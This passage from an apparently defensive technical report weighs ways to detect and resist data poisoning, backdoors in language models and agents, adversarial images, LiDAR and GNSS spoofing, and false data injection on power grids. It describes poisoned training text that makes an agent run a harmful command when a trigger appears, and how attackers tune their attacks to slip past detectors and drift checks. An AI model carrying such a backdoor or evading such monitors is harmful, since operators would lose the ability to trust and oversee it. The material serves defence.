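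This attack also needed far more than 250 documents, since 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents. In the single training run with 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests. The 250 figure therefore applies to a simple behaviour in a raw model, and nobody has shown that so few documents can make a finished agent do something harmful.

Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded more often on larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) taught models to favour one company over a rival, and found that larger models kept less of the effect after clean fine-tuning. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two teams planted different behaviours, and both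 used models much smaller than today's leading ones.

### Where the data came from

Checking provenance, the record of where data came from, assumes that a trusted source contains only what its owner put there. Web pages with comment sections break that assumption. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page ends up in a training set:

3.4% (the page has comments) × 71.9% (text extraction keeps the comment) × 5.5% (the page passes the filters) = 0.13%.

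To get 250 documents into the data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which only about 6,300 would have a comment section. An attacker could do this with automated posting. The researchers simulated the comments rather than posting any. They used the same method to rule out advertisements as a route, because the extracted text does not include their content.

Provenance checks limit who can contribute and let a developer remove a source that later turns out to be bad. They do not examine content, so they have no detection rate. A company that trains only on its own sensor logs has few sources to track, while one that starts from a downloaded model inherits the effects of whatever data the model's maker used. Gu and colleagues simulated a buyer who retrained the last layers of a backdoored US sign model on clean Swedish signs. The new model was 74.9% accurate on ordinary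 signs but only 61.6% accurate when the trigger was present. A matching digital fingerprint proves that a downloaded file is the one its publisher released, but the publisher may have planted a backdoor in it.

### Screening the data

Screening assumes that poisoned items look different from the rest. If they make up a share p of the data, a reviewer who examines about 3/p random items has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The reviewer would need to watch 60 of the driving clips, where p was 5%, and an attentive reviewer would notice a rider who vanishes. At the smallest dose in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer would need to read 600,000 documents.

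Automatic filters can process that much, but they have to catch nearly every planted document. If an attacker plants N documents and the filter catches a share r of them, N × (1 − r) remain. In Souly and colleagues' tests, 100 documents were too few to plant a trigger. Keeping the remainder below 100 requires r to exceed 96% for 2,500 planted documents and 99.6% for 25,000. A language-model developer can tolerate a filter that also discards a lot of innocent text, but a bank that has only a few thousand confirmed frauds to learn from can't lose many of them.

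Standard quality filters are not designed to find poisoned text, and they barely distinguish planted comments from natural ones. In Graf and colleagues' test, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural ones. Having a language model rewrite the text removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

Attackers can also write poisoned training text that is hard for filters to detect. Hu and colleagues tested poison written as sample conversations that demonstrated the harmful command and as ordinary prose that stated the rule, such as a note about a routine software fix. For the file-path trigger in the largest model, the prose succeeded on 92.7% of requests and the conversations on 3.2%. A filter that looks only for fake conversations would therefore miss the more effective attack.

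### Searching a finished model

A buyer often receives a model without its training data, so TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, studied finished models instead of screening data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that emerged from the programme.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the answer. For each possible answer y, the tester looks for a pattern δ that minimises

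average of loss(f(x + δ), y) + λ × size(δ)

over clean inputs x, where f is the model, the loss is low when the model answers y, and λ sets the penalty for a large pattern. Suppose a small square turns every sign into a speed limit, while every other answer needs a pattern that covers half the image. The small square is then a likely trigger. The method assumes that the trigger is compact and has much the same effect on many inputs. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it takes a lot of computing.

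The other method, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running it. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has both clean and backdoored models for comparison. Both methods raise false alarms on clean models, because ordinary training also produces triggers that nobody planted. Detectors tended to overfit to the models used to develop them, and a change in training settings could make them unreliable.

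The same fault appeared in November 2026, when a weight check described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models after the training settings changed. A correction reduced this to 0 of 6, and the check still caught every backdoored model in that run. But zero false alarms among six models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%. The check also withstood attempts to camouflage the backdoor, but the camouflage never altered the layers the check relies on, which an attacker who knew about the check would target first.

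Reese and colleagues consider the older methods obsolete for large language models because these models accept too many possible inputs. Microsoft (2026) announced a scanner for such models in February. It relies on a model having memorised some of its poisoned training examples, so it samples text from the model, collects recurring fragments and tests which ones act like triggers. Microsoft says the scanner's false-positive rate is low (The Hacker News, 2026). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner rebuilt a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code.

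A trigger without fixed wording can escape this search. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model with a backdoor that reacted to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

Testers can also search for triggers without access to the model's weights. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each model's output back to it as the next input. This method found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds across six models, but found none in one of the six. It gave 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. If rounds were independent and these rates applied to every model, 100 rounds would expose a backdoor 89% of the time and wrongly flag a clean model about 16% of the time. A tester should therefore try to reproduce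 any hit before rejecting a model.

A successful search may not find the attacker's own trigger. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), the search mostly produced garbled strings that were unrelated to the planted triggers but worked almost as well. Finding such a string is enough to reject the model, but blocking only that string would leave the original trigger working.

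### Retraining and pruning

Retraining works only if the defender has clean data and the backdoor fades when nothing reinforces it. Ni and colleagues used 3,000 clean images to retrain a model whose backdoor was triggered by a football, and the attack success rate fell to nearly zero. However, they had designed the attack to be easy to learn and had not tried to make it last. Hu and colleagues designed their poison to survive clean training. Their largest model ran the harmful command on 92.0% of requests after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last.

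Pruning removes the parts of a network that seem to carry the backdoor. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when their trigger was present, which makes them obvious candidates for removal. But *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that parts of a language model that reliably signal a trigger often do not control the response. Switching them off rarely stopped the planted behaviour, though switching off certain other parts closer to the output could suppress it.

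Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem because a treated model may still contain some of the backdoor. If a buyer finds a backdoor and can get the model elsewhere, replacing the model is safer than repairing it.

### Watching the model in use

Internal signals that are poor targets for pruning can still help detect triggers. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored triggered inputs higher than normal ones in more than 99% of comparisons, without being given the trigger. The tests used laboratory models with deliberately planted backdoors, and an attacker who knows the probe could train a backdoor to evade it. Triggers are also rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more alarms than staff can investigate,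 as with query detection.

Hu and colleagues recommend watching actions instead, because the harmful command has to run whatever the trigger was. An agent can work in an isolated environment with a list of permitted commands, and ask a person before doing anything risky. Watching actions assumes the harmful one looks unusual. Downloading and running an unknown program looks unusual, but a car accelerates all the time, so its monitor needs separate evidence about what is in front of the car.

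### Systems that learn from their own traffic

If a system retrains on its own traffic, an attacker can also poison it slowly just by using it. The idea predates modern neural networks. Gu and colleagues mention Autograph, a program that learned to recognise malicious network traffic as it ran. Researchers caused it to learn signatures that matched harmless traffic.

Suppose a bank refuses any payment to a certain shop above k times the average payment there, and recalculates the average each month from the payments it approved. Ordinary customers pay A₀ on average. An attacker makes a share s of the payments, each just under the current limit. If this month's average is A, next month's is

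(1 − s) × A₀ + s × k × A.

As long as k × s is below 1, the average settles at

A₀ × (1 − s) / (1 − k × s).

With k = 2 and A₀ = €100, the limit starts at €200. An attacker who makes 10% of the payments can raise it only to €225, but one who makes 40% can raise it to €600. At 50%, the average rises by €50 every month indefinitely. Small shops are therefore the easiest to manipulate. Capping each source's share of the training data is an effective guard. With a cap of 5%, the limit would never pass €211. As with limits on refusals, the bank has to count linked cards and devices as one source.

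A fraudster can use the same route to plant a trigger by making many small, legitimate purchases that share an odd combination of details. The bank correctly labels them genuine, so the model may learn that the combination is safe, and the fraudster can then use it for a large theft. To look for this, the bank can retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out a different source each time, and examine any group of payments whose scores change sharply.

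The bank should also keep a set of trusted cases out of training and test every new version of the model on them. It should compare each new version with the first version as well as the previous one. A model that catches 1% fewer frauds each month may pass every monthly check, yet after a year it catches 11% fewer. The test reveals gradual drift but not a planted trigger, because the trusted cases will not contain the trigger. Reese and colleagues say that defences to stop deployed models from learning new triggers still need research.

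Prices and habits change, so the trusted set needs new cases from time to time. If the bank adds payments because its own model approved them, the attacker can gradually poison the trusted set too. The bank should choose new cases without relying on the model's decisions, for example by adding payments that cardholders have confirmed by phone.

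## Validating inputs before the system acts on them

A running system checks each position report, image or payment as it arrives, and discards or flags the ones that fail. Running the fastest checks first saves computation, because a bank can reject a negative payment in microseconds, whereas some image defences run a model hundreds of times for one picture.

| Layer | Example | What it stops | What it misses |
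|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range | Latitude between −90 and 90 degrees | Corrupt records and crude fakes | Any false value inside the limits |
| Physical plausibility | A car cannot jump 200 metres in a second | Large jumps and impossible objects | Small steps |
| Consistency over time | Small position errors that keep adding up | Steady drift above an allowance | Slower drift |
| Statistical outliers | An ordinary amount at an ordinary shop, but never before together | Combinations that honest data rarely contains | Attacks that resemble honest data |
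| A model that is harder to fool | A sign classifier trained on attacked images | The kinds of change its builders planned for | Other kinds of change |

Every layer also rejects some genuine inputs. If four checks each wrongly reject 1 report in 1,000, and rarely the same one, a car that receives ten position reports a second wrongly discards about one every 25 seconds. When a report fails one check, the car should therefore skip that report and, in most cases, keep driving.

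Range checks use fixed limits, so an attacker who knows the limits can stay inside them. Signal authentication, where a receiver supports it, is a stronger check at the same early stage. Plausibility checks compare each reported position with what the vehicle can physically do. If a car can speed up or brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, then after one second it will be within ½ × 8 × 1² = 4 metres of where constant speed would have taken it, so a larger gap suggests a false report. But an attacker who increases the error by slightly less than 4 metres with each report passes the check every time, and after 60 reports the position is almost 240 metres wrong.

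### Cars that laser beams pass through

A LiDAR object can be physically impossible even if every point in it looks valid. A real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 points, but Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that 60 false points could pass for one. Detection software accepts sparse cars because real cars return few points when they are far away or mostly hidden behind another car. The number of points falls with the square of the distance, so a car that returns 2,000 points at 6 metres returns about 60 at 35 metres. But the three detection models in the study also accepted sparse cars just ahead with nothing in front of them, which is physically impossible. Attacks that imitated sparse cars succeeded about 80% of the time on average, without any knowledge of the models.

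A density check compares the number of points in an object with the number expected for its size and distance. Sixty points out of an expected 2,000 is 3%, which is suspicious unless something stands in the way. An occlusion check uses the fact that a solid car blocks laser beams. For each reported car, the software looks at all the points in that direction and computes

g = (points behind the car) / (points in front of, inside and behind the car).

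A high g means that many beams went through the supposed car. A slower version traces the beams and measures how much of the car's outline is demonstrably empty.

The fast version took about 5 milliseconds per object and the slow one about 100. Sun and colleagues combined them in a defence called CARLO, which uses the slow version only when the fast one gives no clear answer and takes 8.5 milliseconds on average. CARLO cut the average attack success rate to 5.5%. At most 0.5% of the objects it rejected were real cars, all of them at least 40 metres away. An attacker who knew about CARLO and tried to shrink the outline of the fake car did no better. A second design, which builds the sensor's viewpoint into the detection model, cut the success rate to 2.3%. On one model, however, it lowered the detection score for moderately difficult real cars from 76.9% to 74.1%.

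These results assume an attacker who can add at most 200 points, but the phantom wall in Sato and colleagues' later experiments contained over 1,000. A dense phantom whose false echoes replace the true ones behind it would pass both checks, so the 2020 figures are weak evidence of how well the checks work against attackers with newer equipment. The checks also miss hiding attacks, because the software examines only objects it has already detected. To catch hiding attacks, the software has to look for missing echoes or for the random points that flooding leaves.

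### Adding up small mismatches

A cumulative-sum check can catch errors that are too small to notice one at a time. For each report k, the system takes the previous reported position, adds the car's movement since then as estimated from wheel speed and steering, and compares the result with the new report. If r_k is the mismatch in metres, the check keeps a running total

S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + |r_k| − d),

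and raises an alarm when S_k exceeds T. The allowance d covers ordinary errors, and the total never falls below zero, so a long quiet period earns the attacker no credit.

Suppose that d is 0.5 metres, T is 5 metres and reports arrive once a second. An attacker who shifts the position by 1.5 metres per report adds 1 metre to the total each time and sets off the alarm at the sixth report, after 9 metres. A patient attacker shifts it by exactly 0.5 metres per report. The total stays at zero, and after 60 reports the position is 30 metres wrong. The attacker can also use up the threshold itself, which brings the drift to

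60 × 0.5 + 5 = 35 metres.

In an hour the same attacker could reach 1,805 metres. The check allows this because each prediction starts from the previous report, so the reference point drifts with the false position.

A smaller allowance reduces the drift but causes more false alarms. The table is based on the assumption that, without an attack, mismatches along one direction follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The alarm intervals are approximate.

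| Allowance d | Largest drift in 60 reports | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 35 m | About a day |
| 0.4 m | 29 m | About five minutes |
| 0.3 m | 23 m | Less than a minute |

False alarms increase so sharply because the average mismatch without an attack is 0.4 metres here, so with a smaller allowance the total climbs even when there is no attack. Ordinary errors also add to the total during an attack, leaving less room for the attacker's changes, so the drifts in the table are upper limits. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) gives a procedure for setting the threshold to achieve a chosen false-alarm rate, and studies "zero-alarm attacks", which are designed never to set off the alarm.

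Better motion sensors reduce the drift an attacker can cause. If they halve the ordinary mismatch, the defender can halve d and T, and the drift falls to 17.5 metres with the same rate of false alarms. The defender can also add up the mismatches with their signs, keeping a separate total for each direction. Ordinary errors then mostly cancel, while an attacker's steady push accumulates. With d at 0.1 metres and T at 12 metres, false alarms come less than once a day, and the attacker can cause at most 18 metres of drift in a minute and 372 in an hour. However, a steady sensor fault looks like an attack to this version of the check. At 36 km/h, a speedometer that reads 1% too low uses up the whole allowance d. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) uses only the signs, so its check ignores the size of an error.

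### A slow attack on a real receiver

Baweja (2026), in *A Conditional Timing Protection Level*, ran a cumulative-sum check on a recording from JammerTest 2024, a trial in Norway with live false signals. The attack slowly pulled a satellite receiver's clock off by about 1.01 milliseconds, while the receiver reported that its time was accurate to 51 nanoseconds or better. Power grids and mobile networks may need time accurate to a microsecond, about a thousandth of the clock's error.

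The check raised its alarm 560 seconds after the attack began, when the error had reached 993 microseconds, so it prevented almost none of the damage. At the settings Baweja used, the check would never detect a pull slower than about 11 nanoseconds per second, a rate that adds up to almost a millisecond a day.

A comparison between the satellites worked better. Each satellite's signal gives a separate estimate of the receiver's clock error, and in authentic data the estimates agreed to within about 22 nanoseconds. The attacker's equipment did not keep them aligned, and the difference between them crossed the alarm threshold about four minutes before the attack took full effect. The clock was then wrong by 0.3 to 3.7 microseconds, depending on the calculation. Once the alarm sounds, the receiver can ignore the satellites and run on its own clock. Baweja estimates that this limits the undetected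 error to about half a microsecond over the next minute. An attacker with more precise equipment might keep the signals aligned, and nobody knows how often the comparison would miss such an attack.

Learned detectors can combine several of these clues. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) describes one trained on the current mismatch, how fast it is changing and a running total. On one set of driving data, the detector scored a spoofed moment higher than a normal one in 99.3% of comparisons. A mismatch below the normal level still adds nothing to the running total, and the detector assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the motion sensors.

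### Why detectors of altered images kept failing

An outlier check measures how far an input lies from typical honest data. This works reasonably well for a payment with a few dozen fields, but an image has so many values that ordinary variation hides a small change. Suppose an image's 150,000 brightness values vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.25. An honest image's squared distance from the average image, measured in standard deviations, is then about 150,000, and it typically varies by about 550 from image to image. The attack on the linear stop-sign classifier described earlier changed every value by 0.004, which adds about 38 to the squared distance.

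Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are related, so researchers built detectors that look for unnatural combinations, such as too much fine texture. Others trained a second network to tell altered images from clean ones. These detectors often worked against the attacks their inventors designed them to catch, but Carlini and Wagner got past ten of them in 2017. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen newer defences, including some detectors, whose inventors had already tried to test them against attackers who knew how they worked.

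One reason is that a detector gives the attacker only one more condition to meet. If D(x′) is the detector's suspicion score for an altered image x′, and y is the label the attacker wants, the attacker looks for the image that minimises

loss(f(x′), y) + λ × D(x′),

where f is the classifier and λ sets how much weight to put on avoiding detection. The search then avoids whatever trace the detector had learned to recognise.

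There is also a mathematical reason, which Tramèr published in 2022. Suppose a detector accepts every unaltered image and raises an alarm whenever a change of up to size e makes the classifier's label wrong. Given an image that someone has changed by up to e/2, we can search everything within e/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original is within that distance. Any image it finds is at most e from the original, so the classifier labels it correctly. The detector, classifier and search together therefore form a classifier that resists changes of up to e/2, although the search could take impossibly long. This makes reliable detection nearly as hard as building a classifier that resists manipulation. A supplier who claims to have achieved reliable detection but not a resistant classifier should explain how.

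### What adversarial training costs

At each step of adversarial training, the training program searches for the change δ, within a size limit e, that hurts the current model most, and then adjusts the weights w to reduce the damage:

minimise over w: average of [ max over δ of loss(f_w(x + δ), correct label) ].

The public leaderboard RobustBench compares the resulting models. It tests each with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in each of three categories. The first two use tiny photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of thing, and the third uses larger photographs of 1,000 kinds.

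| Test images | Largest change per value | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary model without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1% of the range | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.1% | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 1.6% | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacks still fooled the best model on about a fifth of the images that it otherwise classified correctly. The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often use stronger designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, robust models were less accurate on ordinary images by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. An 8.5-point loss means 850 extra mistakes in every 10,000 ordinary images, so a company that is rarely attacked could make more errors with the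 robust model than without it. Bunzel also found no leaderboard entry newer than 2024, which suggests that progress there has stalled.

These scores apply to faint changes spread across the whole image. A sticker changes a few pixels completely, so it exceeds the size limit for those changes. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust models under several definitions of a small change and found an average gap of 23.5 percentage points for the worst definition. A buyer should therefore ask which kind of change the supplier used in training and have someone test the others.

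### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing provides a proof where adversarial training provides only a test result. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation s to each value, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change shorter than

R = (s/2) × (F(pA) − F(pB))

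can alter the result. F is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, F gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case. Changing the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the winning label loses votes fastest if its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. A change of length R then lowers F(pA) by R/s and raises F(pB) by the same amount. In the example, R/s is 1.28, so both values reach zero and the two labels tie at 50%.

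Spread evenly over 150,000 values, a radius of 0.64 allows each to change by only 0.0017, less than half a step on a 256-step brightness scale. The attack on the linear classifier had a length of 1.55, well outside the guarantee. A change in a single value from black to white has a length of 1, so this certificate does not cover stickers, however small. More noise increases the radius for the same vote, but it also makes the copies harder to classify.

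The system can only estimate pA from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower limit. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), the smoothed classifier uses 10,000 copies, allows a 0.1% chance that the limit is wrong, and gives no answer if the limit is below one half. With these settings, if 9,000 of the 10,000 copies agreed, the radius in the example would fall to about 0.61.

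The voting is slow. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet pictures, with up to 100,000 copies each, at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or almost two minutes per picture. It instead trains a second network to predict the vote. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise instead of sampling it, and is nearly ten times as fast. It reports certified accuracy of 84.3% on CIFAR-10, against 69.8% for the best earlier method, for changes whose absolute sizes add up to at most 0.5. But the calculation assumes that the network is linear near each image, which is only roughly true of real networks, so a buyer should check whether the proof accounts for the difference.

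### Covering the patch

Certified patch defences deal with stickers by covering parts of the image. The best known, PatchCleanser, uses a set of square masks chosen so that at least one will completely cover any patch of a given size, wherever it is. The system classifies the image under each mask in turn and, if all the answers agree, returns that label. If they don't, it keeps each mask that gave a minority answer in place and adds each of the other masks in turn. It returns a minority answer if no second mask changes it. If every minority answer changes, it returns the majority answer.

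The proof requires only that the model label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, a condition that a tester checks. If someone then adds a patch, the mask that covers it leaves the same picture as it would on the clean image, so the model gives the correct label whichever second mask the system adds. A mask that misses the patch may produce a wrong label, but adding the mask that covers the patch restores the correct one, so the wrong label fails the second round. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet this condition.

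This method works poorly on traffic signs unless the classifier is trained on masked signs, because a single mask can cover the digits of a speed limit. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) used 36 masks against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, equivalent to a sticker about 12 centimetres across on a 75-centimetre sign that fills the picture. With an ordinary classifier, the defence certified only 4.8% of the signs and lowered accuracy on patched images from 76.6% to 74.6%. After training on masked signs, the same defence certified 60.0%, and accuracy on patched images rose to 85.7%.

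The defense lowered accuracy on clean signs from 99.2% to 93.7%. Certifying one image takes 666 runs of the classifier, one for each mask and each pair of masks. In use, 36 runs are enough if the answers agree, but an attacker can force a longer calculation by making them disagree. Saxena and colleagues trained each model only once. They tested digital patches on 2,000 images, so the figures still need to be confirmed on printed stickers.

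On ImageNet, the loss of accuracy can be much smaller. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images against a patch covering 2% of the picture, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 84.8% to 83.9%. The paper's own method certified 75.5% and needs only one round of masks. The proofs show that the masks cover every possible patch position six times. However, the method accepts any label that exactly six masked copies agree on, and the proofs do not rule out a patch that produces six votes for a wrong label. A buyer should rely on the 62.1% figure until a proof rules out such a patch.

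### What a certificate does not cover

A patch certificate covers only one patch, up to a stated size. It does not cover a patch slightly larger than the masks allow for, or several separate stickers like those in the best-known stop-sign attack. It also does not cover projected light or a scratched lens, which can affect the whole image.

The certificate also usually applies to clean test images, not to the live camera image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a patch defence for images with several labels, uses its certification procedure only for evaluation. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proved that the usual check under pairs of masks can never certify a live image whose patch has fooled the undefended model. The defence may still return the correct label for such an image, but the system has no proof of this when it has to act.

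Zhou and colleagues use up to four masks at once to fill this gap. Their method returned a correct, certified label for 35.1% of the ImageNet pictures in which a small patch had fooled the undefended model. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, did so for none. But their method certified only 39.5% of clean images against a patch covering 2% of the picture, while PatchCURE certified 53.4%. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the live picture contains at most one patch.

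A label that stays the same under every mask can still be wrong. If the model misreads a dirty sign the same way each time, a live check will certify the mistake. A certificate for a sign classifier also doesn't cover the detector that finds the sign or the planner that acts on the label. An attacker can even mislead the car without changing any pixels, by putting up a genuine stop sign on a motorway. The image passes every check and the classifier reads it correctly, so the car needs a map or other evidence to know that the sign does not belong there.

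## Cross-checking sensors against one another

A false input can pass every check applied to it alone, so a system also needs other evidence about the same quantity. If an attacker can falsify at most f of the independent sensors measuring that quantity, the system needs f + 1 sensors to detect the attack and 2f + 1 to outvote the false readings.

If at most f sensors can give false readings, then with f + 1 sensors at least one reading is correct, so the readings cannot all agree on a false value. If they disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which readings are false. With 2f + 1 sensors, the correct readings always form a majority. With only 2f sensors, f false readings could agree and tie the vote. To guard against one false altimeter, a drone therefore needs two altimeters to detect a false reading and three to keep a reliable estimate of its height.

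Even correct sensors rarely agree exactly, so a system that votes on their readings can use the median, or middle value. If three speed sensors report 19.8, 20.1 and 35 metres per second, the average is about 25 but the median is 20.1. One false reading can shift the median between the two correct readings but not beyond them.

### Sensors that fail together

The rule counts only sensors that an attacker has to fool separately. Suppose an attacker can fool each of three sensors 10% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker fools at least two sensors, and so wins a majority vote, 2.8% of the time. If half of each sensor's 10% comes from a shared weakness that affects all three at once, the attacker wins 5.8% of the time.

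Some shared weaknesses are obvious, since two satellite receivers on one vehicle pick up the same false signal, and two cameras that use the same model will probably misread the same sticker. Other shared weaknesses are hidden in the vehicle's design. For example, some vehicles use satellite positioning to correct the distortion that their own movement causes in a LiDAR scan, so a false position can also corrupt the LiDAR data. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this attack is practical yet, because the published version needs a copy of the victim's LiDAR data. They also describe how sound that disturbs motion sensors can disrupt a camera's stabiliser and blur its picture.

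Designers can choose sensors with different weaknesses. For example, flight controllers such as Pixhawk carry several motion sensors that resonate at different frequencies, so a single tone is unlikely to disturb them all. In the card check, the payer's phone supplies both the location and the device identity, so the bank should count them as one source. The shop terminal's location is a better comparison because the payer does not control it.

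A defender can check whether sensors are independent by listing what each pair shares: the incoming signal, clock, power supply, map, calibration, software and training data. An attacker who can reach any shared item can affect both sensors, so their agreement counts as evidence from only one.

### Three meters and one equation

In many systems, few sensors measure the same quantity, but several measure related ones. Suppose two power lines carry x₁ and x₂ megawatts into a junction and a third line carries everything away. If we ignore losses, the meters on the three lines read x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂.

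A residual test estimates x₁ and x₂ from all three readings, choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. It raises an alarm if that sum is too large. The table shows what happens when the true readings are 10, 20 and 30.

| Attacker's change | Readings | Estimates of x₁ and x₂ | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Add 5 to the first | 15, 20, 30 | 13.3, 18.3 | 5/3, 5/3, −5/3 |
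| Add 5 to the second | 10, 25, 30 | 8.3, 23.3 | 5/3, 5/3, −5/3 |
| Subtract 5 from the third | 10, 20, 25 | 8.3, 18.3 | 5/3, 5/3, −5/3 |
| Add 5 to the first and third | 15, 20, 35 | 15, 20 | 0, 0, 0 |

If the readings are correct, the first two add up to the third, and the test measures only how far they are from doing so. A single false meter leaves a mismatch of 5, which the estimate spreads evenly over all three meters, so the test can detect the error but can't identify the false meter. If the attacker changes the first and third readings together by 5, the sum still holds and the residuals are zero, although the estimate of x₁ is wrong by 5.

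Small changes to one meter can also pass. If ordinary meter errors have a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 3.84 on the sum of squares gives a false alarm in 5% of tests. The single change of 5 produces a sum of 8.3, which exceeds the threshold, but a change of 3 produces a sum of only 3, which does not.

A fourth meter that reads x₁ − x₂ would make it possible to tell which meter is false, provided only one is. Adding 5 to the first meter would then leave residuals of 10/3, 0, −5/3 and −5/3, a pattern that no other single false meter can produce. Extra meters help most when each adds an equation that the others do not imply.

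### False data that leaves no residual

For m meters and n unknowns, engineers write

z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x the list of unknowns, e the meter errors and H a table of m rows and n columns. Each row of H gives one meter's dependence on the unknowns, so in the example the rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If x̂ is the estimate of x, the residuals are z − Hx̂.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can choose any list of errors c and add a = Hc to the readings without changing the residuals. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, so the new residuals are

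z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

In the example, c = (5, 0) gives a = (5, 0, 5), the change that went undetected. Before this result, engineers had assumed that tests for faulty meters would also detect malicious readings.

An attacker who controls k meters must leave the other m − k readings unchanged. This gives m − k equations for the n numbers in c, and such equations always have a non-zero solution when there are fewer of them than unknowns. Control of any m − n + 1 meters, or any two in the example, is therefore enough for an undetectable attack.

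Real grids can be much easier to attack than this formula suggests, because each reading depends on only a few unknowns. In a standard test grid with 300 junctions and 1,122 meters, the formula requires an attacker to tamper with more than 800 meters. But Liu, Ning and Reiter needed only 10 in most cases to inject a chosen error into one chosen unknown. When any undetected error was acceptable, their program found an attack on at most four meters in about a tenth of a second.

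The three researchers acknowledge that both requirements for the attack are hard to meet. The attacker has to know the grid's layout, which power companies usually keep secret, and alter readings before they reach the estimation software. The 2009 work also used a simplified linear model of the grid. Xiao and Weng (2026) found in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that residual tests can also fail under the full non-linear model if the false readings obey the power flow equations.

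*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that, under the linear model, a defender can detect these attacks if and only if a set of "basic" measurements is protected. A basic set consists of n meters whose readings are enough to determine every unknown. If the attacker cannot change those n readings, the only possible c is zero. In the example, protecting the first two meters works, but protecting only the third does not, because the attacker can add 5 to the first meter and subtract 5 from the second.

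The test grid would need about 300 protected meters, just over a quarter of the total. Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015) object in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation* that absolute protection of any meter is a very strong assumption. They treat each meter's protection as dependent on how much the defender spends on it, and look for the cheapest defence.

The same weakness affects every check that compares fields with a known formula. A borrower who changes the loan amount and recalculates the monthly instalment passes the arithmetic check described earlier.

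### Which report should count

When a camera reports a pedestrian and the LiDAR doesn't, the software needs a rule for resolving the disagreement because it cannot take a median. The choice of rule determines which attacks become easier. Suppose an attacker can fool each sensor 20% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
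| One sensor alone | 20% | 20% |
| Two sensors, either report counts | 4% | 36% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 36% | 4% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 10.4% | 10.4% |

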